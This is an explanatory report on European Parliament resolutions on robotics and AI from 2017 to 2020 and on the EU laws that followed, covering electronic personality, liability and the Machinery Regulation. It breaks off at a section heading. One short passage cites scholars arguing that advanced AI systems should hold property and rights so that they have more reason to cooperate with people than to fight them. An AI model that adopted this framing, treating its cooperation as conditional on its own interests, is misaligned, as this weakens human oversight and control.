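# European Parliament resolutions on robotics and AI, 2017 to 2020, and the binding EU law that followed

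## How the European Parliament asks for laws it cannot propose

The European Parliament is the directly elected chamber of the European Union (EU). Between February 2017 and October 2020 it adopted resolutions on robots and artificial intelligence (AI) that covered harm caused by machines, ethical limits on AI, and patents and copyright. A resolution states Parliament's view and is not binding. By the end of 2024 the EU had a binding law on AI, the AI Act, along with a new directive on liability for defective products and a new regulation on machinery safety. Those laws include some of Parliament's ideas nearly unchanged and others in altered form, and they leave some out. It is harder to tell whether the resolutions caused any of the overlap, because many other bodies were writing about AI in those years and Parliament cannot propose laws itself.

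### Who proposes and who decides

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes proposals for laws. Parliament and the Council, in which ministers from the national governments sit, then amend the proposal and vote on it. Under the usual procedure, both must approve an identical text before it becomes law (Gill, Albaladejo and colleagues, *Examples of Parliament's impact*, 2024). The paper, from Parliament's own research service, puts the average time from proposal to signature at about 22 months. The AI Act took nearly 38. The three institutions negotiate much of the final wording in closed meetings called trilogues. The result is usually either a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, or a directive, which each member state must first write into national law.

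The Commission holds the right of initiative, the power to propose EU laws, almost alone. A European Parliament fact sheet lists a few exceptions, such as the rules on Parliament's own composition and the election of its members, but none concerns technology policy. On all other matters, Parliament can only ask the Commission for a proposal, a right it has had since the Maastricht Treaty of the early 1990s.

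Parliament has long wanted the right to propose laws itself, known as the right of initiative, on the democratic grounds that voters elect its members directly and that members of most national parliaments can table a bill. Best (2020), in *The EU agenda and the right of initiative*, sides with the Commission in rejecting this demand, largely on grounds of "Better Law-Making", the EU's programme for consulting the public and assessing costs and effects before a law is proposed. The Commission has far more staff for this work than Parliament does. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a proposal most needs an electoral mandate or preparation at the start. The compromise so far has been to leave the right of initiative with the Commission and tighten its duty to answer Parliament's requests.

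### An opinion, a request and a vote on a bill

The headline of AI Business' *European Parliament votes in favor of legal ethics and liability framework*, a report on the October 2020 votes, can mislead newcomers. Parliament can vote for AI rules under any of three procedures, and only one of them makes law.

The simplest route is an own-initiative report (file code INI), which a parliamentary committee writes without a Commission proposal to react to. One member, the rapporteur, drafts the report and steers it to a vote of the full Parliament, which adopts it as a resolution if more members vote for it than against. The resolution often calls for new legislation, but legally it remains an opinion.

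An Article 225 request, coded INL, also starts in a committee and ends as a resolution, but Parliament uses it to formally ask the Commission to submit a proposal. Under *Article 225* (European Union, 2016) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, Parliament may make such a request on any matter where it considers an EU act necessary to implement the Treaties, if "a majority of its component Members" votes for it. If the Commission submits no proposal, it must tell Parliament why.

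The phrase "component Members" refers to all the seats in the chamber, so an abstention or an absence has the same effect as a vote against. In February 2017 Parliament had 751 seats and a request needed 376 votes. By October 2020, after the United Kingdom had left, it had 705 seats and a request needed 353. A committee that chooses the INL route therefore needs broad support across the political groups. If the request passes, the Commission must give a reasoned answer, but the treaty allows it to refuse. Gill and colleagues describe the Commission's discretion over such requests as broad.

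The third procedure, coded COD, begins only once the Commission has made a proposal. Parliament's amendments then have legal weight, since nothing passes without its agreement. If the Commission's proposal leaves out a rule that Parliament requested in a resolution, Parliament can vote to add it, but the Council must also agree.

### The deadlines of 2010

The treaty sets no time limit for the Commission's answer. The *Framework Agreement on relations between the European Parliament and the European Commission* (2010) does set time limits, and it was in force when Parliament adopted all of the AI resolutions discussed here.

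After any resolution, INI or INL, the Commission had three months to report in writing on what it had done about Parliament's specific requests, including those it could not follow. It could take a month longer if a request called for more exhaustive work. For an Article 225 request, it had to report on the concrete follow-up within the same three months, then either make a proposal within one year or include it in the next year's work programme, the Commission's annual list of planned initiatives. If it did neither, it had to give Parliament detailed reasons. For the two AI requests that Parliament adopted on 20 October 2020, the reply was due by 20 January 2021, and the one-year deadline for a proposal was 20 October 2021.

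The weak point in this arrangement is that the Commission can comply by listing a proposal in its work programme, even if the proposal itself comes much later or never. Under the same agreement, the Commission had to explain when it could not deliver something it had listed, which is a fairly light penalty.

The agreement also covered cases where the Commission withdraws a proposal. The Commission had to give a detailed explanation beforehand, but only if Parliament had already adopted a first-reading position, its first formal vote on the bill. Parliament had not adopted one on the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025.

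### Von der Leyen's pledge and its later wording

In her *Political Guidelines* of July 2019, Ursula von der Leyen, then a candidate for Commission president, went beyond the 2010 agreement. She supported a right of initiative for Parliament. When a majority of its members asked for a legislative proposal, she wrote, "I commit to responding with a legislative act". The act would have to respect proportionality (the EU should do no more than its aim requires), subsidiarity (the EU should act only where member states cannot do the job well enough themselves) and better law-making. She also promised that commissioners would work with Parliament while it drafted resolutions requesting legislation.

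Parliament took this as a firm offer. Its news item, *Ursula von der Leyen presents her vision to MEPs*, reported a commitment to propose legislation in response to every resolution that won the necessary majority. The item left out the conditions, under which the Commission can cite subsidiarity and decline without breaking its word if it thinks a subject is better left to national law.

A second gap seems more important for AI. The pledge covered whether the Commission would respond with legislation, but not what the legislation would say, so a proposal on the same subject with quite different rules would honour it. The Commission proposed an AI regulation in April 2021, six months after Parliament had requested one, but this proves little about who shaped its contents.

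The pledge also came too late for Parliament's 2017 request for robotics legislation, made under the previous Commission president, Jean-Claude Juncker. It did not cover ordinary own-initiative resolutions, because von der Leyen referred expressly to Article 225.

Five years later, in her *Political Guidelines* of July 2024 for a second term, von der Leyen wrote that the Commission had "made good on that commitment" by answering Article 225 resolutions with legislative proposals. Parliament's overall record with such requests is much more mixed than she suggested. She also made a milder commitment for 2024 to 2029, that commissioners would take part in "structured dialogues" with parliamentary committees about these resolutions. She still supported Parliament's right of initiative, but she did not repeat her pledge to respond with a legislative act.

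### The revised agreement of 2026

In the same guidelines, von der Leyen promised to revise the 2010 agreement. She and Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, listed better follow-up to Article 225 resolutions among the principles for the revision in a *Joint Statement* (2024), which the Commission published that October. The negotiators reached a provisional deal in September 2025. Parliament approved it on 11 March 2026 by 446 votes to 100, with 72 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *A new agreement for relations between Parliament and the Commission* (2026). The two presidents signed it on 28 April, according to the European Commission's *Commission and European Parliament sign agreement fostering closer partnership* (2026), and it was to take effect on publication. A European Commission catalogue entry (2026) dates the published text 12 May 2026.

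Both deadlines survive, three months for a reply and one year for a proposal or a place in the following year's programme. What changed is mostly the work around them, and the European Parliament (2026) took on a fair share of it. Under the text annexed to its decision:

- Parliament must tell the Commission when it intends to draw up a request, and the responsible committee must invite the Commission to discuss the draft.
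- Every request must come with a report that explains why an EU law is necessary and takes account of the expected burden and the cost. The committee may ask the Commission for technical advice on this.
- The Commission must answer in a specific communication. If it declines, it has to give detailed reasons, respond to points raised about the benefits of acting at EU level, and analyse possible alternatives where appropriate.
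- A request may seek the amendment or repeal of an existing law.

The last item is useful to anyone who wants to change AI rules now, because there is an AI Act to amend. The reporting duty is a partial concession to Best's point. If Parliament wants its requests to count for more, it has to do more of the preparation that the Commission does for its own proposals.

The Council objected even to this. In a draft letter to both presidents (Council of the EU, 2026), it complains that the agreement puts Parliament in a better position than the Council, although Article 241 of the treaty gives the Council a comparable right to request proposals. It singles out Parliament's new right to technical support from the Commission when designing pilot projects linked to a request, and reserves the option of going to court. Andrew Duff, a former member of Parliament, thought a lawsuit unlikely, given the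 size of the majority for the agreement (*Testing "Mutual Sincere Cooperation"*, Verfassungsblog, 2026). The Council has a stake in the dispute because governments lose some control of the agenda whenever Parliament's requests become harder to refuse.

### Four resolutions and the laws to set beside them

Four of Parliament's resolutions on robotics and AI from these years bear most directly on later EU law. Three are Article 225 requests. The fourth, on intellectual property, is an ordinary own-initiative resolution, so neither the one-year deadline nor von der Leyen's pledge applied to it.

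| Resolution | Rapporteur | File | For–against–abstaining | Acts and proposals for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil law rules on robotics, 16 February 2017 | Mady Delvaux | 2015/2103(INL) | 396–123–85 (or 451–138–20) | Machinery Regulation (2023), Product Liability Directive (2024), AI Act (2024) |
| Ethical aspects of AI, 20 October 2020 | Iban García del Blanco | 2020/2012(INL) | 559–44–88 | AI Act |
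| Civil liability for AI, 20 October 2020 | Axel Voss | 2020/2014(INL) | 626–25–40 | Product Liability Directive, AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) |
| Intellectual property and AI, 20 October 2020 | Stéphane Séjourné | 2020/2015(INI) | 612–66–12 | AI Act, for its duties on training data |

Official sources conflict on the 2017 vote count. The European Parliament's press release gives 396 votes to 123, as does Insurance Journal (2017), but the summary in Parliament's legislative database, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), gives 451 to 138. Both counts exceed the 376 votes that the request needed, but on the lower count it passed with 20 votes to spare, while the requests of 2020 had more than 200. For the ethics vote, the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020) and Silicon Republic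 give the same count.

### How to tell influence from coincidence

When the Commission makes a proposal, it can keep, change or drop each idea from a resolution, and a later amendment can restore a dropped idea. Sorting ideas this way takes little more than comparing two texts, but explaining the result is harder, and four tests help.

1. Did the resolution come first? The date to compare is the Commission's earliest public commitment to the idea, which may be long before its formal proposal. The Commission had published a white paper on AI regulation in February 2020, eight months before Parliament's three resolutions of that October.
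2. Does the wording match? A shared odd phrase or an unusual threshold is good evidence. Shared words such as "human-centric" or "trustworthy" are weak evidence, since everyone in the field was using them.
3. Does the Commission cite the resolution? Its proposals open with an explanatory memorandum that sets out the background and the reasons. After 2019 it had a political motive to mention Parliament's requests whether or not they had affected the draft, so a citation shows that officials knew of the text and not much else.
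4. Is there an earlier rival source? Candidates include older EU product law and the ethics guidelines of 2019 from the Commission's own expert group on AI.

The fourth test does the most to prevent false credit, and all the institutions have reasons to skip it. Parliament's October 2020 press release, reposted by PubAffairs Bruxelles as *Parliament leads the way on first set of EU rules*, described Parliament as among the first institutions to recommend what AI rules should contain. Gill and colleagues, writing for Parliament's research service, quote a study for one of Parliament's committees that calls own-initiative reports a "widely underestimated and unrecognised tool" for shaping the EU's agenda. That may well be right, but both publications were written for Parliament.

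The deadlines in the 2010 agreement had also appeared in a resolution. In February 2010 the European Parliament (2010) asked for a report within three months, and for either a proposal within one year or a place in the next work programme. The agreement followed later that year with almost the same sentence. The date and wording therefore suggest that the resolution was the source, but the agreement's opening lines do not mention it. They refer instead to the guidelines and statements of the Commission president, José Manuel Barroso. According to the summary by Parltrack (2010), Parliament's starting point was a set of commitments Barroso had already given. Parliament very probably supplied the sentence, but the promise may have been Barroso's.

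## The 2017 robotics resolution and the proposal for electronic personality

Parliament's first resolution on robots has 68 paragraphs and a long annex, covering topics from drones to the training of surgeons. Its best-known clause is about treating the most advanced robots as legal persons who must pay for the damage they cause. Parliament presented this idea as one option for the Commission to study and left it out of the directive it formally requested.

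### From a working group to a draft

On 20 January 2015 Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics and AI, with members from the committees for industry, the internal market and employment as well as its own. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, became rapporteur. Delvaux (2017) states in *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* that the group's main aim was to draft civil law rules, which settle who owes compensation to whom. The legal affairs committee handles civil law and the ethics of new technology, which probably explains much of why Parliament began with liability and codes of conduct. The AI Act, by contrast, is mostly about what companies must do before they sell or use a system.

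The group could draw on RoboLaw, a research project the EU funded between 2012 and 2014, in which lawyers, engineers and philosophers studied how European law should treat robots. The Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, led the project. Its *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics*, published in September 2014, covered self-driving cars, surgical robots, robotic prostheses and care robots. Delvaux's draft has a separate heading for each of these subjects and also covers drones. The overlap suggests that RoboLaw was a source for the draft's list of subjects. It is much weaker evidence about the origin of electronic personality, since lawyers had been discussing personhood for machines for decades. The American jurist Lawrence Solum published an article on it in 1992.

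The draft report that the European Parliament published on 31 May 2016 went further than anything its members later adopted. Delvaux proposed strict liability as the rule, so that a victim would have to prove only the damage and its link to the robot's behaviour. She also called for an EU agency for robotics and AI and a status of electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations". She warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and, if nobody prepared for it, threaten humanity's capacity to control its creation and "to ensure the survival of the species".

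Sources in Brussels described the draft as far-fetched, according to the Luxembourg news outlet Delano, and the Commission seemed unenthusiastic about both a new agency and a law on robot liability.

### What the amendments took out

The legal affairs committee, and then the full Parliament in its vote, softened most of the stronger provisions in the text.

| Subject | Delvaux's draft, May 2016 | Committee report, January 2017 | Resolution, February 2017 |
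|---|---|---|---|
| Taxing robots | Companies report what robots and AI contribute to their results, for tax purposes | Examine a tax on a robot's work or a fee for using it | Nothing |
| Basic income | Member states should seriously consider it | Open a debate that includes it | Nothing |
| Liability | Strict liability as the rule | Commission to choose between strict liability and "risk management" | Same as the committee |
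| Electronic persons | With "specific rights and obligations" | Responsible for damage, "in the long run" | Same as the committee |
| EU agency | Create one | Consider one | Consider one |
| Group claims by consumers | Nothing | An option to study | Nothing |
| AI surpassing human intellect | Possible within a few decades, with a risk to human control and survival | Possible in the long term | Same as the committee |

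Delvaux's draft did not propose a robot tax, but it laid the groundwork for one. Its annex would have obliged companies to disclose how many smart robots they used, how much they saved in social security contributions by using them, and how much of their revenue came from robotics and AI. The committee removed that duty. The tax proposal came from Eleftherios Synadinos, a Greek member who sat outside the political groups. His amendment, in the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), a file of changes to the draft's opening clauses, suggested examining a tax on the work a robot performs, or a fee for using and maintaining one, to fund support and retraining for people who lost their jobs. The committee adopted his wording almost unchanged as recital K of its report. Recitals are the "whereas" clauses that open a resolution and give its reasons, so the robot tax never went further than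 a suggestion in the preamble that the idea be examined.

In her recommendations, Delvaux invited every member state to consider a basic income. The committee reduced this to a call for an "inclusive debate" about work, tax and social security, with basic income as one possible subject. Two Dutch liberals, Marietje Schaake and Matthijs van Miltenburg, had proposed a recital in favour of a European debate on the idea. Their group nevertheless joined the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) in asking for the paragraph to be voted on in two parts, as the minutes of the sitting show (the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), in the Polish edition). Members kept the part about studying the effects on social security and rejected the part about basic income. Both groups also asked for separate votes on the robot-tax recital and on group claims by consumers,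 and neither passage is in the adopted text.

Delvaux blamed "the coalition of the right" for refusing an open debate, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*, and told reporters that members had refused to consider possible harm to the job market. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, argued instead that robots raise productivity and so create jobs, according to Insurance Journal. It pointed to the German car industry, which has both many robots and many workers. Parliament took a middle position, keeping a recital drafted by Schaake and two other liberals stating that robots might not automatically replace jobs but that low-skilled work was more exposed. It also asked the Commission to monitor which jobs were appearing and disappearing.

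Delvaux herself had more to do with the retreat on liability. Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)* lists an amendment in which she replaced strict liability as the rule with an in-depth evaluation by the Commission, which would choose between strict liability and what she called the risk management approach. Under that approach, the person best able to minimise a risk and deal with its effects is liable, whether or not they were negligent.

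A less noticed change to the liability section also matters for the personality debate. In the draft, the more autonomous a robot was, the lower the responsibility of the people around it should be. In the adopted version, the greater a robot's capacity to learn and the longer its training, the greater the responsibility of its trainer should be. The committee also added that responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot "at least at the present stage". The liberals asked for a separate vote on those six words, which leave open the possibility of holding robots responsible later, and Parliament kept them.

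This report uses the lower of the two published counts of the final vote, 396 to 123, because Agence Europe and EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) also give it. The narrow margin helps explain why members who wanted a resolution of any kind might have accepted one without basic income.

### What Parliament requested

In paragraph 65 the European Parliament used Article 225 to request a directive on civil law rules for robotics, following the recommendations in the annex. In paragraph 51 it said the law should cover questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years and be combined with guidelines and codes of conduct. Some of Parliament's other proposals were demands, but it asked the Commission only to consider or investigate others.

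- **Paragraph 1, a definition of smart robots.** Such a robot gains autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapts its behaviour to its surroundings, has at least some physical body and is not alive. The ability to learn is optional.
- **Paragraph 2, a register.** Advanced robots in specific categories should go into an EU-wide register where this is relevant and necessary, and the Commission should write the criteria.
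- **Paragraph 3, human control.** Parliament considered it essential to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". It also warned about emotional attachment to robots, above all among children, elderly people and people with disabilities.
- **Paragraph 12, explanations and a "black box".** It should always be possible to give the reasons for any decision made with the help of AI that substantially affects someone's life. Advanced robots should carry a recorder that stores every transaction, including the logic behind the robot's decisions.
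- **Paragraphs 15 to 17, an agency.** The Commission should consider designating a European agency for robotics and AI, with a proper budget, its own regulators and outside experts in technology and ethics.
- **Paragraph 23, test areas.** The Commission should draw up uniform criteria that member states would use to choose places where people may test robots in real conditions, such as streets.
- **Paragraphs 57 to 59, insurance and a fund.** Compulsory insurance, as for cars, could cover harm caused by robots, and a compensation fund could pay where no insurance exists.
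- **Annex, access to source code.** Investigators should be able to get the source code, the input data and the construction details after an accident. The same access should help to keep robots safe and working.

The definition of a smart robot requires a physical body, so it would have excluded a chatbot or a program that decides who gets a loan. Parliament did not apply this limit consistently. The rule on explanations covers any decision made with the aid of AI, and the annex refers to the liability "of robots and of artificial intelligence", but the register and the insurance scheme were only for robots. A law that followed the annex closely would not have covered most of the AI systems that worried legislators a few years later.

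Paragraph 12, by contrast, is too demanding. Parliament adopted a demand Delvaux had introduced in committee, that it "must always be possible" to reduce an AI system's computations to a form people can understand. Engineers could not do that for a large neural network in 2017. The proposed black box is much easier to build, because a machine can log its inputs and actions even if no one can explain them, but recording "the logic" is difficult for the same reason.

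Insurance and the fund are firmer than paragraphs 57 and 58 suggest. There Parliament called insurance "a possible solution", but in the annex it wrote that an obligatory scheme "should be established" and that a fund should supplement it. The annex sets out the content of the requested directive, so this is the wording that counts. (The later fate of both ideas belongs to the history of the EU's liability laws.)

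The annex ends with a Charter on Robotics, which the amendments left almost unchanged. It contains a code of ethical conduct for engineers, a code for the committees that review research ethics, and two "licences", one for designers and one for users. The licences are lists of advice whose items begin with phrases such as "You should", and nobody would issue or revoke them. The engineers' code is explicitly voluntary and rests on four principles familiar from medical ethics: do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, and share the benefits fairly.

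The designers' licence contains several concrete items. Designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", as far as reasonable design objectives allow. They should make a robot's decisions traceable, ensure that people can tell they are dealing with a robot, and get approval from an ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment. The code for engineers adds reversibility, meaning that a robot should have a model of which of its actions it can undo, so that a user can return to an earlier, safer state. Users may not turn a robot into a weapon.

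Paragraph 3 of the resolution requires human control "at all times", but the charter's provision for a kill switch, the mechanism that would deliver that control, is qualified, and the charter is not binding. Some members preferred a non-binding approach. Michał Boni, a Polish member of the EPP who drafted the civil liberties committee's opinion, told the chamber that this was "not the time for strong regulation" and recommended soft-law principles and the code of conduct (European Parliament (2017)). In the same speech he asked for the possibility of registering and monitoring all AI, a strong measure by most standards.

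### The wording of paragraph 59(f)

In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" all possible legal solutions in the impact assessment for its proposal, the study of costs and effects that comes before a draft law. Parliament listed six solutions. The first five concern insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for those who pay into a fund, and a registration number linking each robot to its fund.

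The sixth, 59(f), is a new kind of legal status that the EU might introduce "in the long run". The most advanced autonomous robots, and perhaps others, would then count as electronic persons and would have to pay for the harm they do. That status might also apply to robots that make autonomous decisions or deal independently with other people.

Parliament asked for a study of a status that would apply only to some robots, at an unspecified later date. Delvaux's draft gave electronic persons "specific rights and obligations", but the adopted text mentions only the obligation to pay. The committee also removed her suggestion that a fund could take part in "financial operations in the interests of the robot", such as receiving investments, donations or payment for the robot's services.

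The annex does not mention electronic persons. The Commission could therefore have met the formal request in full with a directive on definitions, registration, insurance and a fund, without creating a new legal status.

However, members chose to keep the clause. The liberals had asked for a separate vote on 59(f), which gave members an easy opportunity to remove it. Even critics of the draft had thought it worth asking whether robots might need a new legal status. Kaja Kallas, the Estonian liberal who later became her country's prime minister, proposed softer wording under which it "might become necessary" to assess a new legal category for fully autonomous robots.

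### One accident, and who would pay for it

Suppose a care home uses a robot to lift patients out of bed, and the robot adjusts its grip based on experience. It uses a grip that nobody programmed and drops a patient, who breaks a hip and needs care costing €300,000. The nurse followed the instructions, the home maintained the machine, and the manufacturer tested it properly.

Under fault-based liability the patient may get nothing because nobody was careless, and this gap worried Parliament. The patient could claim against the manufacturer for a defective product under the 1985 EU directive without proving carelessness, but would have to prove a defect, which is hard when a robot has changed since it left the factory.

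Under strict liability, the patient does not have to prove carelessness, only the injury and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. Whoever the law names must then pay, but Parliament did not name anyone. If the law named the care home, the home would owe the full €300,000 despite having done everything right, and the patient would bear the risk of the home going bankrupt.

Under compulsory insurance, an insurer would compensate the patient. The annex suggests that producers should buy the cover, so the price of the robot would include its cost, and care homes and their patients would each pay a small part. If the producer had let the policy lapse, the compensation fund would pay instead.

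Under electronic personality, the patient would claim against the robot. Its registration number would lead to its fund, so the patient would not need to work out whether the designer, the trainer or the home caused the error. But a robot has only the money people have set aside for it. If the patient is owed €300,000 and the fund holds €100,000, the patient is €200,000 short unless the law also allows a claim against the people and companies involved. Parliament did not address that point.

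| Rule | What the patient must prove | Who pays | If the payer has only €100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | Someone was careless | Nobody, in this case | Does not arise |
| Strict liability | Injury and its cause | The person the law names, such as the care home | Patient is €200,000 short |
| Insurance plus a fund | Injury and its cause | The insurer, or the fund if there is no cover | The fund may fill the gap, depending on its rules |
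| Electronic personality | Injury and its cause | The robot, out of its own fund | Patient is €200,000 short unless people are liable too |

This shortfall is hard to reconcile with paragraph 52, in which Parliament insisted that, except for damage to property, a victim should not receive less merely because "a non-human agent" had caused the harm. Delvaux's draft dealt with the problem by capping only property claims at the size of the fund. Someone other than the robot would then have to pay any part of an injury claim that the fund could not cover. A large enough compulsory insurance policy would also solve the problem, but the compensation would then come from the insurer, and giving the robot legal personality would change little except who is named in the claim.

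### The argument over electronic persons

Parliament reasoned that the more independently a robot acts, the less sense it makes to treat it as a simple tool of its manufacturer, owner or user, and the harder it becomes to trace a particular harm to a particular person. If a robot with electronic personality had its own assets and could be sued, victims would not have to find that person. Parliament also thought the traditional rules of contract inapplicable where machines choose their trading partners, negotiate terms and conclude agreements. A robot with legal status could itself be a party to such an agreement.

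Supporters of electronic personality cited the company as a precedent. A company is not a human being, yet it can own property, sign contracts and owe damages, and its shareholders normally lose no more than they put in. On this view, an electronic person is a similar legal device and implies nothing about consciousness or dignity. Limited liability might also encourage investment, since a manufacturer could calculate its maximum loss in advance.

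Opposition began well before the vote. In 2016 the European Parliament's own policy department published a study of the draft for the legal affairs committee, in which the French jurist Nathalie Nevejans urged members to resist calls for a legal personality "based on science fiction". Gilles Lebreton, a French member, proposed deleting the recital about robots' legal nature and wanted the text to state clearly which humans were responsible for a robot's decisions. After the committee approved the report on 12 January 2017, with 17 of the 21 members present in favour, a French bioethics site objected that the amended version was even worse than the draft (Gènéthique's *European Parliament*).

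In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, also rejected legal personality for robots and AI. It argued that liability makes manufacturers careful because harm costs them money, and that this pressure weakens if the robot owes the money instead. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the related point that year, in the academic article *Of, for, and by the people*, that companies could use electronic persons as a shield by putting risky activities in the name of a machine with few assets.

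The best-known criticism came in April 2018, when more than 150 specialists in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter to the Commission. Nevejans was one of its main organisers. The signatories rejected the premise that nobody could prove liability for self-learning robots, and blamed it on an exaggerated view of what robots could do. They also argued that no existing model of legal personality suited robots. Treating robots like natural persons would give them human rights, which would conflict with the rights of humans. The company model did not fit because humans always represent and direct a company. The trust of English law, under which one party manages property for the benefit of another, also needs a human in charge as a last resort.

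In reply, Delvaux told *Politico* that she was not sure legal personality was a good idea, but was increasingly convinced that existing law could not deal with self-learning machines, and wanted all the options considered. This is a fair description of paragraph 59. The signatories' point about human rights also does not apply to the adopted text, since Parliament had dropped the word "rights" and nobody had proposed giving robots the status of a natural person.

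Their objection to the premise is much stronger, and parts of the resolution support it. Parliament acknowledged in one recital that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot did. If so, someone could have to pay for an accident even if no human had been careless. Parliament also described the 1985 directive as covering only manufacturing defects, but it covered unsafe designs too. The gap in liability law was therefore smaller than the recitals suggested, and legislators could close it by making a named person or company strictly liable and requiring insurance. Electronic personality would add only a single defendant, which a registration number linked to an insurance policy can also provide.

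The comparison with companies is harder to dismiss. The signatories were right that people stand behind every company, but people would also stand behind an electronic person, because somebody has to pay into its fund. The difficulty is that the fund may be too small. Over a long time, company law has developed rules against owners who set up a company without assets to avoid their debts, such as minimum capital and personal liability for abuse. Parliament proposed no equivalent for robots, so the warnings about a liability shield seem justified.

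### Rejection in 2020, and the position in 2026

By 2019 the Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies had concluded that it was not necessary to give autonomous systems a legal personality, since existing persons or bodies could and should answer for the harm. Parliament agreed in paragraph 7 of its October 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI, stating that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". It added that harm from such systems is nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with them, and that where the exact cause is impossible to trace, the law can hold liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk.

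The match in wording and the order of dates suggest that Parliament took this conclusion from the expert group, though by then it was also the common view among the idea's critics. Three years and eight months had passed since the vote on paragraph 59(f), with a European election in between. Parliament had asked whether electronic personality would be useful and had decided that it would not, so the Commission was not responsible for blocking it. In the terms used here, the idea was dropped, and Parliament never tried to restore it.

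No EU law in force in December 2026 recognises an electronic person. The AI Act places its duties on people and organisations, such as the providers and deployers of AI systems. In 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI that advises against legal personality for AI systems. In the United States, Idaho passed a law to prevent it in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024.

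Some scholars have since revived the question for different reasons. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), argue that advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for harm. They reason that a system with something to lose has more cause to cooperate with people than to fight them. The electronic person proposed in 2017, by contrast, would have had a duty to pay damages but no rights.

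## The Commission's reply and its turn to AI ethics, 2017 to early 2020

In May 2017, the month its three-month deadline ran out, the Commission answered Parliament's request for a robotics directive. The reply, which Parltrack lists as SP(2017)310, did not promise one.

The Commission saw no need for the new agency for robotics and AI that Parliament had requested, and offered an advisory body instead. This also left the proposed register of advanced robots without a body to run it, since Parliament had wanted the agency to do so, as Mańko (2017) explained in *New laws needed for robots*, written for Parliament's research service. The Commission never proposed an agency or a register for robots.

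The Commission said it would study definitions. Seven years later, the term "smart robot" had still not entered EU legislation, according to Mahler's *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (2024).

On liability and safety, the Commission pointed to reviews it had already begun of the 1985 directive on defective products and the 2006 directive on machinery. In January 2017, a month before Parliament's vote, it had also opened a consultation on who should pay when autonomous systems cause damage.

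The 2010 agreement allowed the Commission to refuse as long as it gave reasons, so the reply was within the rules. The reply also makes it difficult to credit Parliament with what followed. The two reviews began before the vote, so the vote cannot have prompted them, although the resolution may have affected which questions officials asked.

### What became of the machinery review

The machinery review ended in a law. Since 1989 the EU has required makers of machines to assess the risks, meet essential health and safety requirements and attach the CE mark, after which they can sell the machine in every member state. According to Parltrack, Parliament asked in 2017 that testing and approval of a robot in one country should suffice for the whole EU, but the law on machinery already provided for this.

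In an evaluation published in May 2018, the Commission found the 2006 directive broadly sound but asked whether it could cope with digital technology. In April 2021 it proposed the AI Act and, on the same day, a regulation to replace the directive. Parliament and the Council adopted the replacement as the Machinery Regulation on 14 June 2023, more than six years after the robotics resolution.

The regulation does not rely on the word "robot", as Mahler notes, but a physical robot will normally count as machinery unless an exclusion applies, such as those for weapons, seagoing vessels and certain vehicles. The legislators also avoided the term "AI". The Commission's 2021 proposal had listed software with a safety function, "including AI systems", among the products that need an outside check. The adopted text refers instead to "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" in components that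 rely on machine learning to keep people safe, as quoted in IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. Mahler thinks this wording was meant to cover a developing technology without tying the law to a fixed definition of AI, which the EU had not yet settled in 2023.

The maker of a machine that learns must limit it to a defined task and movement space, so that nothing it learns takes it beyond what the risk assessment covered. People must be able to correct the machine, and it must record data on its safety-related decisions, which the maker keeps for a year. If a learning component has a safety function, the maker cannot certify it alone, and an independent testing organisation, known as a notified body, must assess it.

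Separate rules cover autonomous mobile machinery. For example, depending on the risk assessment, the maker of a hospital robot that carries medicines (an example close to one of Mahler's) can confine it to a zone such as the pharmacy wing, where trained staff work, or equip it to detect people and obstacles, as it would need to in a public corridor. Either way, the robot must have a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The robot should also respond to people appropriately and communicate to its operators what it is about to do and why.

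Mahler finds gaps in these rules. The regulation does not specify when a human must actually be supervising, and the user, not the maker, often decides what tasks a robot performs and where. The legislators left much of this to technical standards.

| Parliament's 2017 request | Machinery Regulation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of intelligent machines "at all times" | A supervisor can stop, restart or move an autonomous mobile machine to safety | Changed |
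| A "black box" that records every transaction and the logic behind decisions | Safety-related decision data, kept for one year | Changed |
| Access to source code for accident investigators | Authorities can demand the source code or programming logic of safety software to check compliance | Changed |
| Attention to people's emotional attachment to robots | Makers must address psychological stress from working with the machine | Changed |
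| A definition and a register of advanced robots | Nothing | Dropped |

The first three rows look like Parliament's influence, and Mahler also sees a reflection of its wish for robots that people can predict and direct. But most of this could have come from other sources. Makers already had to reduce psychological stress on operators under the 2006 directive, and an international technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people appeared in 2016, a year before the resolution. The recorded data also serve a narrower purpose than Parliament intended. Makers keep them only to show an authority that the machine complies, so an injured person would have to rely on another law to use them as evidence.

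Mahler calls the Machinery Regulation a "limited and conservative fulfilment" of Parliament's vision and treats it as part of the Commission's piecemeal response. This probably overstates the resolution's influence. The review that led to the regulation began before the resolution, and the regulation keeps the structure of the older machinery laws and includes nothing distinctive to the resolution, such as its definition or its register. Parliament at most added weight to questions officials were already asking.

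### How machinery left the AI Act's main regime

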